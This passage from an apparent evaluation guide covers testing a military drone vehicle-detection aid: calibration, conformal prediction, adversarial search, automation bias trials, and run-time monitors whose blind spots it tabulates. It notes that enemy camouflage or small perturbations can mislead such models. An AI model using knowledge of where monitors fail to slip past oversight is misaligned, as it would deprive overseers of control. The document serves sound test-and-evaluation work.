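In a random test of 500 vehicles, the aid would miss about 12 of the 475 in the open and about 12 of the 25 beside buildings. The overall score looks excellent, but the 5% of vehicles beside buildings account for about half the misses. Testers who sort the misses by location will probably notice this.

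Average recall also depends on the share of vehicles in each position, which the enemy can change. If the enemy learns to park beside buildings and half the vehicles end up there, average recall falls to about 74%, even though recall in each position is unchanged.

Testers should therefore report results for separate groups, but when there are many small groups, some can look bad by chance. If the aid's true recall is 92% everywhere and testers divide 500 vehicles into 20 groups of 25, there is still about a one-in-five chance that it finds 19 or fewer vehicles in at least one group. Testers should retest any suspicious group on new images of the same kind.

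Averages are a poor guide to extreme errors in forecasts too. If a fuel forecast's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one day, an error of more than five days would occur less than once in a million forecasts. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, large errors in learned models do not become rare so quickly, and extreme outliers are not unusual, especially for inputs far from the centre of the training data. Under the guidebook, testers should therefore characterise average and worst-case performance separately, perhaps with different methods.

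### How much repeated runs differ

Repeated training on the same data can produce different models. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* lists several causes, including the random numbers used to start training, the random order of the examples and differences between versions of the software libraries. The Department of Defense manual directs testers to account for this, but its passage on the subject gives no number of training runs to compare.

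Suppose the developer trains the vehicle aid five times, and the five versions have recalls of 88%, 90%, 91%, 92% and 94% on the same test images. Their average is 91%, and their standard deviation s is about 2.2 percentage points. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, testers can calculate a limit that the next version will exceed with 95% confidence:

r̄ − t · s · √(1 + 1/m) = 91 − 2.13 × 2.24 × 1.10 ≈ 86%.

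Here t comes from a standard table and allows for there being only five runs. If a supplier shows testers the version that scored 94%, they are seeing the result of a lucky run. The brigade can still use that version if it passes on new images, but it should not expect the next retraining to do as well.

Repeating the flight is a different test, because no two photographs of a scene are identical. The guidebook warns that a model's sensitivity to small changes, which it calls brittleness, may make a result impossible to reproduce in practice. The brigade can measure this by flying past the same 100 parked vehicles twice in an hour. Suppose the aid marks 92 vehicles on each flight, but only 86 are the same. Recall is 92% both times, but the aid gave different answers for 12 vehicles.

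This variation is a problem for an analyst who expects to see the same truck marked again, but the brigade can also use it. The aid marked 98 of the 100 vehicles on at least one of the two flights, so a second pass would find most of the vehicles missed on the first. It would also give the analyst more false alerts to check.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The aid attaches a score to every alert. An analyst will naturally read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the alert is right, which is correct only if the aid is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in unfamiliar settings, calls a detector calibrated when, for example, predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

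To check calibration, testers group alerts by score. The table uses invented scores for one condition from the previous section, woodland in overcast weather, where 94 of the aid's 300 alerts were correct.

| Score | Alerts | Average score | Correct alerts | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 130 | 65% | 13 | 10% | 55 points |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 80 | 75% | 20 | 25% | 50 points |
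| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | 85% | 25 | 50% | 35 points |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 40 | 95% | 36 | 90% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each group:

(130 × 55 + 80 × 50 + 50 × 35 + 40 × 5) / 300 ≈ 44 points, or 0.44.

The aid is badly overconfident. One likely reason is that military vehicles were much more common in its training data than in the brigade's images. The scores are still useful because higher ones are more often right. Testers can correct them by telling the analyst to read 0.65 as 10% and 0.75 as 25%. They should check this correction on other images, and it will hold only while the conditions and the share of military vehicles stay roughly the same.

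A well-calibrated aid can still be inaccurate or even useless. If the aid gave every alert a score of 0.31, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 31% of alerts are correct, but the analyst could not tell a strong alert from a weak one. This weakness worsens the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the alert's score and y is 1 for a correct alert and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. If each alert is assigned its group's average score, the Brier score is about 0.36 for the original scores, 0.22 for the constant score and 0.14 for the corrected scores.

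Vehicles that the aid never marked have no alert and therefore no score in the table, so calibration does not account for them either. An aid can have well-calibrated scores and still miss half the vehicles.

### Two experiments with overhead images

Two recent experiments show how accuracy and confidence can change with conditions. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used a drone simulator to photograph a city from above in different weather. The US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. The researchers trained six object detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction, one on 1,000 images without weather effects and the other five on images dominated by rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. They then tested the detectors on three sets of 1,000 images with several kinds of weather at once.

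The detector trained without weather effects found 62% of objects when tested without them, but only 27%, 14% and 35% in the three mixed sets. Its precision fell from 75% to 35%, 16% and 50%. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, fell from 0.68 to 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41. The detectors trained on bad weather all did better, with F1 scores of 0.55 to 0.57 on the first mixed set and 0.48 to 0.57 on the third. None scored above 0.32 on the second, so training on one kind of weather did not ensure good results on every mixture.

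Rules that discarded implausible detections raised the first detector's precision from 35% to 62% on the first mixed set. These rules cannot restore objects the detector missed, and its recall fell slightly, to 25%. The study used simulated images and one detector design, and did not measure how much results would vary across repeated training runs, so the exact size of the drop may not carry over to a real drone.

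The second experiment measured confidence as well. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) used 16 image models, half of them pre-trained on satellite or aerial pictures, to classify images from four public sets. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images, the models were right 84% of the time on average. The table shows how that average changed.

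| Change to the images | Accuracy at severity 3 | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Some of this is unsurprising, since cloud covers the whole image at the highest severity. The models' confidence, which remained high, is more worrying. For models pre-trained on overhead images, the average calibration error rose from 0.03 on clean images to 0.40 under cloud at severity 3, and the calibration errors were almost always towards overconfidence.

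Common remedies did little to reduce the error. The researchers tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a single number to make its confidence more or less extreme. They chose the number using clean images, as a developer would normally have to, and the error under cloud rose from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging several classifiers helped only partly. Another type of classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

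The models' confidence scores also stopped helping to identify mistakes as the images got worse. Units often hope to let an aid handle the cases where its confidence is high and give the rest to a person. Lehmann and colleagues simulated this by removing the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. As image quality fell, the gain in accuracy on the remaining answers shrank to nothing. Testing on clean images was also a poor way to choose a model, since the models' ranking by calibration error on those images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud.

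The damage was artificial, and the researchers trained a small classifier on top of each model without adjusting the model itself. The models also classified whole images instead of finding objects in them. There is some evidence that fully retrained detectors can behave differently. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a study of road scenes, found that YOLO-family detectors kept a calibration error of 0.03 or less in every kind of weather tested, while other designs did worse. These figures fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that confidence becomes less reliable in poor visibility.

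In other work on road scenes, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) finds that corrections applied after training lose most of their benefit on corrupted inputs, although those that account for how unfamiliar an input is work better. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier study in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence in fog, but the detector still got worse at locating objects. It also points out that a threshold chosen on familiar images does not guarantee a particular miss rate in new conditions. The brigade's testers therefore need to measure both recall and calibration in each main part of the operating range.

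### Conformal prediction and its condition

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed frequency, a stronger result than a corrected score. It works with any model, however opaque.

Suppose testers want the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. They collect 999 labelled objects that the developer did not use in training. For each object, they subtract the model's probability for the correct label from 1, so a large result means the model was badly wrong. They sort the 999 results from smallest to largest and use the 900th as the limit. In general, with n objects and a permitted error rate α, the limit is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

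If the limit is 0.7, the aid's answer for a new object includes every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. An object with a probability of 0.85 for "military" gets the answer "military". One with 0.55 gets the answer "military or other", so the analyst can see that the aid has not narrowed the answer to one label.

The guarantee follows from how the results rank. If the new object comes from the same source as the 999 others, its result is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and whenever it is, the set contains the right label.

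The argument depends on the new object resembling the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations are common. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on images like those used to set the limit, but failed when the images changed, and also when only the frequency of each diagnosis changed. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that the failure can be large in prediction tasks with data from the COVID-19 pandemic. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the right answer 84% to almost 100% of the time in validation, but 12% to 100% of the time on later data.

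Even without any change, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it does not extend to subgroups. This matters for rare targets. Only 100 of the brigade's 10,000 objects are military vehicles, so the aid could leave "military" out of the answer for all of them and still be right about more than 90% of the 10,000 objects. Testers can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each label, using only military vehicles to set the one for "military".

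Researchers have adapted the method to cope with changes in the data, usually by accepting vaguer answers. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recovered some of the lost reliability on standard image datasets, but with larger sets of possible answers. In the extreme case, an aid would answer "military or other" for every object, which is always correct but useless. Another option is to collect new labelled images in each new region and set the limit again. A few hundred labelled objects from the brigade's first flights in a new area might be enough, provided they come from many flights.

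The method can also put a margin around the position of an object. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to runways seen from aircraft. A similar margin could set how wide an area a drone searches when it is sent to look at a truck.

### Searching for the worst result

Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. If the aid fails badly in 0.1% of the situations within its operating range, a random test of 500 cases has only a 39% chance of including at least one of them. To learn how bad the worst result can be, testers have to search for it deliberately.

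Testers can begin with a sensitivity test. They take images with known answers, change each one slightly and count how often the aid's answer changes. They might make the image 10% darker, blur it by one pixel or rotate it by five degrees, since the correct answer stays the same. If the aid stops detecting 40 of 500 trucks after a one-pixel blur, it is fragile, and dust on the lens could cause similar failures. The result applies only to the images and changes that testers tried, so an aid that withstands blur may still fail in glare.

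Adversarial search uses each result to choose the next test. In the previous section, the aid found 96% of vehicles from 1,000 metres, 92% from 3,000 and, unknown to the testers, only 60% from 1,700. Suppose the aid is tested in a simulator on the same vehicles from 2,000 metres and finds 85% of them. That is below a straight line between the results at 1,000 and 3,000 metres, so the search program tries 1,500 and 1,800 metres, then tests more heights around the lowest results until it finds the dip. A real search would vary light, angle and background at the same time.

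The guidebook notes that the tools for this kind of automated search assume an accredited simulator, because nobody can fly thousands of sorties in the order a program selects. Weaknesses found in simulation may come from the simulator itself, so testers should confirm the important ones in flight.

Some searches look for ways an enemy could deliberately make the aid fail. The National Academies committee reports that a small disturbance, perhaps invisible to a person, can make a model misclassify an object, and that an enemy can mislead an aid through camouflage and deception in the field, without access to its software. The committee therefore wants red teams, groups that play the enemy, to work closely with testers. A test report for operators can describe the effect of such a weakness, for example that the aid may overlook altered vehicles, and keep the method of causing that effect in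 a restricted annex.

One confirmed failure disproves a claim that the aid always works across some range of conditions, but it does not give a failure rate, because testers deliberately search the conditions where they expect the aid to fail. A search that finds no failures proves little, since a better search might find one. If the developer trains the model on the failures that testers found, testers need to search again, because the new version may have weaknesses elsewhere.

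### What a mathematical proof can add

Formal verification can sometimes replace the search with a proof that covers every input in a defined set. For an image of a truck that the aid marks correctly, testers might want to show that changing each pixel by up to two shades of grey cannot lower the score below the 0.6 threshold. Even a small image allows too many such changes to test one by one.

One approach is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the last step of a very simple model computes the score as 0.5 + 0.02 × (a − b), where a and b are results of earlier steps. If the permitted changes keep a between 10 and 12 and b between 4 and 5, then a − b is at least 5, which proves that the score is at least 0.60. If b can reach 6, the calculated minimum is 0.58 and the proof fails.

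A proof of this kind can fail even when the aid has no fault. The calculation assumed that a could be at its lowest while b was at its highest, and perhaps no real image produces both. In a large network, these pessimistic assumptions accumulate over many steps until the range is too wide to be useful. Other methods, including those that treat the network as a set of constraints and look for a violation, can be more exact but take much more computation.

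Size has long been the main obstacle. The guidebook cites a tool called Neurify, which in 2018 verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, the simple computing units that make up such models. The result was notable at the time, but the network was far smaller than a modern language model. The guidebook also warns that most formal methods reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round them, often coarsely in learned models. A proof that assumes exact numbers may therefore not hold perfectly for the software on the drone's ground station.

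More fundamentally, testers can prove only what they can define. They can specify that each pixel changes by no more than two shades, but nobody has a formula for every possible image of a truck in haze. A proof about 500 truck images doesn't cover a 501st truck, or the same truck from another angle. Formal verification is probably most useful for small components with exact inputs, such as a program that uses speed and height to decide when to switch the aid off.

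### Stating a result with its conditions

A figure such as "92% recall" will soon appear in briefings without the test that produced it. Testers can make this less likely by writing the conditions into the same statement as the number. For the vehicle aid, the statement might read:

*On ten flights over the brigade's area in June 2026, version 2 of the aid, with its threshold at 0.6, marked 460 of 500 military vehicles (92%). The flights took place in daylight, with visibility above 5 kilometres and from heights of 500 to 3,500 metres. Allowing for similarities between vehicles on the same flight, the test supports a recall of at least 87%. The weakest group was vehicles beside buildings, where the aid marked 13 of 25. Its scores overstate the chance that an alert is correct. Nobody tested it at night or on vehicles under nets. This result does not apply after a change to the model, camera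 or threshold.*

The statement adds the qualifier that the assurance case lacked. It also shows that the test supports only 87%, short of the 90% the brigade required. The brigade can pay for more flights, accept the lower figure or keep the aid out of service, but it should not drop the word "supports" and report a pass.

Each detail lets a later reader check whether the result still applies. For example, the brigade may have changed the threshold since the test. The number of flights matters as much as the number of vehicles, and someone reading in January can see from the date that the test involved no snow. A full report would also include the number of false alerts per 10,000 objects and how much the results varied between training runs.

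An analyst cannot use all of this during a flight. The screen could show only the limits that apply that day and a corrected probability beside each alert, while the commander's report could give the lower bound and the result for the weakest group. If a briefing slide has room for only one figure, "at least 87% in clear daylight" is safer than "92%".

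## Testing the operator and the aid together

The commander receives the analyst's report, which depends not only on the vehicle aid's 92% recall but also on which alerts the analyst rejects and how carefully the analyst searches the areas of the screen where the aid shows no box. Testers cannot predict that report by testing the software alone, so they have to treat the analyst and the aid as one system.

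The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, inside and outside its operating range. Operational testers must also find out whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome, and whether the instructions users receive are good enough. The manual sets no pass mark for these abilities. Its "workload" measure covers how much work the system can handle, so testers also need to measure the strain on the operator.

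Programmes should start testing the operator and the aid together before the final trial. The Department of Defense guidebook includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming in testing during development, because problems discovered late lead to costly rework. *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), the department's older general instruction on testing, calls for actual operators to work through complete scenarios in a controlled environment before operational testing.

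### How an accurate model can lead to worse decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead an analyst to confirm a haystack as a target because the aid drew a box around it (an error of commission), or to overlook a tank because the aid drew no box (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. An analyst whose reliance is calibrated accepts the aid's advice where it is usually right and checks it closely where it is often wrong.

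Accuracy can encourage automation bias, because checking seems pointless after hours of correct advice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found more automation bias errors among people whose aid was constantly accurate than among people whose aid varied in accuracy.

Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with the Patriot missile system in 2003 that killed three people. Automated tracking and identification failed, and the units routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues give the American warship Vincennes as an example of aversion. By their account, its combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification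 and shot the aircraft down.

Some simple algebra shows when an analyst improves on a model. Suppose the aid labels each object "military" or "other" and is right about a share a of them. The analyst rejects a share w of the right labels and a share c of the wrong ones. With only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer, so

team accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

The analyst and the aid together are more accurate than the aid alone only if the analyst corrects more errors than he or she introduces. This requires (1 − a)c to be greater than a·w, where a is the aid's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong labels that the analyst corrects, and w is the share of its right labels that the analyst rejects. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the analyst must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. If the aid is right 98% of the time, the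 analyst must be more than 49 times as likely to do so. As the aid improves, a moderately careful analyst therefore becomes more likely to lower the combined accuracy.

### Designing a trial for the vehicle aid

Suppose the brigade and its neighbours can supply 20 analysts. In the first part of the trial, each analyst judges two sets of 200 objects, one with the aid's labels and one without. Half the analysts use the aid for the first set and the other half use it for the second, so practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Some analysts judge each set with the aid and others judge it without, so testers can compare answers about the same images.

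Testers should take the wrong labels used in a trial from the aid's own record of mistakes, because errors they invent may be too obvious, like a box around an empty field. They should also show errors about as often as they occur in real use. An analyst who sees a wrong label every minute will become suspicious, and the trial will understate automation bias.

The second part is a full three-hour shift with a day's images and 360 alerts, which leaves 30 seconds per alert. Radio calls interrupt the analyst, as they would in the brigade. Testers record the time for each decision, the number of calls the analyst misses and the analyst's own workload rating. They also include frames with vehicles that the aid fails to mark, because errors of omission cannot show up in a trial made only of alerts.

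In the third part, testers check whether analysts understand the aid. They show the analyst 40 new scenes, half of them outside the operating range, with thick haze, snowy farmland or a drone flying too high. Before the aid runs on each scene, the analyst predicts whether it will find the vehicle. An analyst who always answers "yes" will do well inside the range, where the aid finds about nine vehicles in ten, so the scenes outside it are a much better test of understanding. Testers then introduce a fault without warning, such as boxes that lag behind moving trucks, and time how long the analyst takes to notice and switch the aid off.

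The analysts should receive only the training and instructions that the brigade will provide in service. If a developer stands behind them and answers questions, the results will not measure how well the analysts and the aid perform without that help.

### A team that does worse than its model

The table gives invented results from the first part of the trial, averaged over the 20 analysts.

| Measure | Aid alone | Analyst alone | Analyst with the aid |
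|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 200 | 180 | 160 | 172 |
| Correct acceptance: right label accepted | Not applicable | Not applicable | 164 of 180 |
| Wrong rejection: right label rejected | Not applicable | Not applicable | 16 of 180 |
| Correct rejection: wrong label rejected | Not applicable | Not applicable | 8 of 20 |
| Wrong acceptance: wrong label accepted | Not applicable | Not applicable | 12 of 20 |
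| Time per object | Under 1 second | 30 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 0 to 100 | Not applicable | 65 | 45 |

With the aid, the analysts were faster, less strained and right about 12 more objects than without it. But together they scored 86%, while the aid alone scored 90%, because the analysts corrected eight of the aid's errors and introduced 16 of their own.

Comparing aided and unaided analysts on the same images shows how the advice affected their answers. Unaided analysts correctly identified 14 of the 20 objects that the aid got wrong. Analysts using the aid identified only eight, so the wrong labels caused six more errors. On the other 180 objects, correct labels raised the number of correct answers from 146 to 164. Without the unaided analysts' results, testers could not tell whether people accepted the 12 wrong labels because of the aid or because the objects were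 hard to recognise.

These results do not justify removing the analyst. The eight corrections may include an ambulance, which could matter more than 16 trucks wrongly dismissed. Testers should look first at what the analysts rejected. If it was mostly small vehicles they could not make out at normal size, a better zoom control might solve the problem.

Testers would not have predicted the 86% from separate tests of the analyst and the aid, and the combined result may not lie between the two separate results. In Singh's (2025) simulation involving improvised bombs, the performance of human-AI systems did not fall between the expected limiting cases. When the map was enlarged but the bombs were no more densely placed, the relative performance of some arrangements of people and machines changed considerably. A simulation cannot show how real analysts would behave, but this one gives testers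 a reason to repeat the trial when the brigade changes the area or the way analysts use the aid.

Hourly results from a full shift can reveal problems that an average hides. Suppose each analyst confirms 86 of the aid's 90 true alerts and 12 of its 270 false ones. The report then contains 86 of the 100 military vehicles, which meets the requirement of 85, but 12 of its 98 entries are wrong, which is more than one in ten. If each analyst confirmed two false alerts in the first hour, three in the second and seven in the third, the brigade could try two-hour shifts before asking for a new model.

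Twenty analysts are a small sample, however many images they see. Together they judge 400 wrong labels, but some analysts trust the aid more than others and will accept more of them. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the formula for vehicles on the same flight gives a divisor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 400 decisions carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. Adding analysts would therefore provide more information than showing the same analysts more images.

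### Experiments on automation bias in military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment of this kind, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft from partly hidden images, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still being tested.

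People's knowledge and experience of AI affected how often they changed their answer after advice from the algorithm. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The evidence is indirect, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to welcome advice. The estimates at the upper end of the scale also rest on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

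Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the image, cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the survey participants. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the survey participants.

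The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates aversion. Only about half the advice was right, so the figure would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. The paper says the analysis covered only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but its 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice counted. The figure therefore seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer. The brigade's testers can avoid this problem by reporting separately the cases in which analysts would have disagreed with the aid.

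Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot show that it does. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%, although the difference in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for skill. None of the cadets was a working analyst at the end of a shift, and the design could not measure errors of omission. The two experiments mainly show that testers of the vehicle aid should recruit the people who will use it, including those with little experience of AI.

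### What the Air Force's DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, in Las Vegas since April 2025. Software companies build tools for battle managers, the officers and airmen who direct aircraft and weapons, and the Air Force compares work done with and without them. In the first experiment, crews set a baseline without the tools and then worked through similar scenarios with them, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Because the baseline came first, some of any improvement could come from practice.

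In the second experiment, in July 2025, the task was to choose a weapon for a target already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software's accuracy was "on par" with human performance.

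A crew cannot use 300 options per problem unless something sorts them. At 30 seconds each, reading 6,000 options would take 50 hours. The release also mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time and would have been valid more than 90% of the time after one adjustment. If 30% of 6,000 options were invalid, the crew would have 1,800 invalid ones to avoid. The final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools, but the release gives no separate accuracy figure for the people using them. It also doesn't define a valid recommendation or give the number of operators. A human-performance unit collected workload data, but the release includes none of its measurements.

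In the third experiment, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up courses of action for problems such as attacking a distant target or moving aircraft to another base. According to *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans met that standard.

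The release omits several facts that a tester would need: who the judges were, whether they knew which plans came from a machine, and how many plans there were. A result of 29 valid plans out of 30 would round to 97% but support a true rate of only about 85%, whereas 291 out of 300 would support about 95%. The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and the top score in a group is usually due partly to luck. The most important omission is a figure for operators who used the tool. Without it, the release compares people to software, not people using the tool to people working without it.

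Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, added further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave operators problems outside their normal training, time pressure and unclassified approximations of the data they knew. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text for its software. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The results are good evidence that software can quickly produce plausible plans from well-prepared data, but weak evidence that it improves a trained crew's decisions.

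Reports on the 2026 events have not filled the gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that decisions were much faster in a follow-on held in May, but the data were still being analyzed at the time. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions workload data from a later event but gives no figures. The Air Force may well have better numbers that it has not released. The most useful would be the share of a tool's invalid plans that operators accepted.

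### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

Developers often propose to help the analyst judge when to rely on the aid by showing more information, such as a confidence score or a highlight on the parts of the image that influenced the model. A score can help only if it is accurate, and the vehicle aid's raw scores are badly overconfident.

People respond to signs of reliability whether or not they are deserved. In the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The researchers interpret the difference as well-calibrated trust, and it is reasonable to give more weight to a tested system. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An on-screen badge reading "fully tested" could have the same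 effect in a snowstorm, where the tests do not apply. The experiment did not show a confidence score for each answer, so it is only indirect evidence about confidence displays.

Kahn and colleagues say that explanations can also make misplaced trust more likely if they are simplistic or demand a lot of mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. They cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of designs that make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A highlight around a haystack shows where the model found its evidence, but the analyst still has to judge whether the object is a truck.

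The brigade could test an explanation by showing it to half the analysts. Suppose those who see it accept 174 of the 180 right labels and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. The team's score rises from 172 to 177, but only because the analysts accept almost everything, and they now catch three errors instead of eight. An explanation that improves judgement should raise acceptance of right labels without raising acceptance of wrong ones, so testers need to report both rates.

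An analyst can easily verify one of the vehicle aid's alerts independently by opening the camera's original frame. The model works on a shrunken copy, so the original shows detail that the model never had. But if this check adds 15 seconds to each alert, 360 alerts take four and a half hours instead of three, and the brigade would have to reduce them to 240 or find more analysts.

### Human review as a safeguard

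Supporters of human review argue that people catch errors because they know things the machine does not. An analyst may remember that farmers are harvesting this week, or that a friendly convoy is due on the road. In the full-shift trial, the analysts rejected 258 of 270 false alerts that would otherwise have reached the commander. Kahn and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that education and training can reduce automation bias. They also argue that if standing orders tell operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the individual operator. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for such training.

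Critics reply that speed and volume can lead operators to approve outputs by habit rather than review them. Kahn and colleagues describe scholars' warnings that operators may become passive recipients of a machine's output and exercise less judgement in targeting. The pressure is growing. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, needed 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

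These figures do not show how carefully anyone reviewed a target. In the best-known alleged case, early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge targets proposed by a system called Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues think this account is probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept.

A unit's approval rate does not show whether its analysts are checking the aid's advice. If the aid is right 99% of the time, an analyst who checks carefully and one who clicks "confirm" without looking will have almost the same approval rate. To tell them apart, testers need to see how each responds to known errors. The brigade's testers could plant the same false alerts in shifts of 120, 360 and 1,080 alerts, which give analysts 90, 30 and 10 seconds per alert. If analysts reject 98%, 96% and 70% of the planted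 alerts respectively, their review is a real safeguard at the first two speeds but misses 30% of the errors at the fastest.

The commander can then limit the number of alerts per shift, add analysts or restrict how the reports may be used. A rule that "a human confirms every target" doesn't specify the pace of confirmation, so nobody can tell from the rule how much protection confirmation provides, regardless of who is legally responsible for the decision.

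## Checks at run time, after updates and in service

A trial of the vehicle aid and its analysts covers one version of the software, in conditions that testers chose. Once the brigade relies on the aid, the weather and the enemy's habits change and the developer delivers new versions, so the brigade needs to keep checking the aid in service. Software can examine each image as it arrives, testers can repeat their tests after an update, and staff can compare the aid's answers with the truth over the following months.

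### A monitor and a fallback

A run-time monitor checks whether people should rely on a running system's current output. If not, a fallback takes over, either a simpler method or a person. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this arrangement run-time assurance. A decision module (the monitor) chooses, for each input, between a learned model that performs well on average and a less capable but more dependable alternative.

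For the vehicle aid, the fallback could be an analyst who searches the image by eye, or a program that marks whatever has moved between two passes of the drone. The program would miss parked trucks, but it would not mark haystacks.

The guidebook suggests four questions that the monitor might consider. The table applies them to the vehicle aid.

| Question | Check for the vehicle aid | What the check can miss |
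|---|---|---|
| Is the system in a state that was rare or unknown in training? | Compare the drone's height and camera angle with those of the training flights | An unfamiliar scene, such as snow, from a familiar height |
| Does the input lie outside the range of the training, validation and test data? | Compare the image with the most similar training images | A truck under a net in an otherwise ordinary scene |
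| Does the output lie outside the range of outputs seen in training? | Count the alerts per image, and work out the length of each marked object from the drone's height | A box of ordinary size around a haystack |
| Would a very small change to the input alter the output? | Run the model again on slightly darker and blurred copies | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |

The monitor can compare an image with the training data using the same method that finds leaked images. A trained model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures the distance from the new image's list to the nearest list from the training data. It raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a limit. To set the limit, testers can measure this distance for 1,000 images that the developer did not train on, all from within the operating range, and use the 950th smallest distance. About 5% of later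 images from the same conditions will then exceed the limit.

This procedure sets the rate of false alarms, but not the share of unfamiliar images the monitor catches. To measure that share, testers need images from outside the operating range, such as night scenes.

The check for small changes is simpler. If a truck scores 0.62 in the original image but 0.57 and 0.58 in two altered copies, the monitor can flag the box as doubtful. But with two copies per image, the ground station has to run the model three times as often.

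### Counting a monitor's alarms

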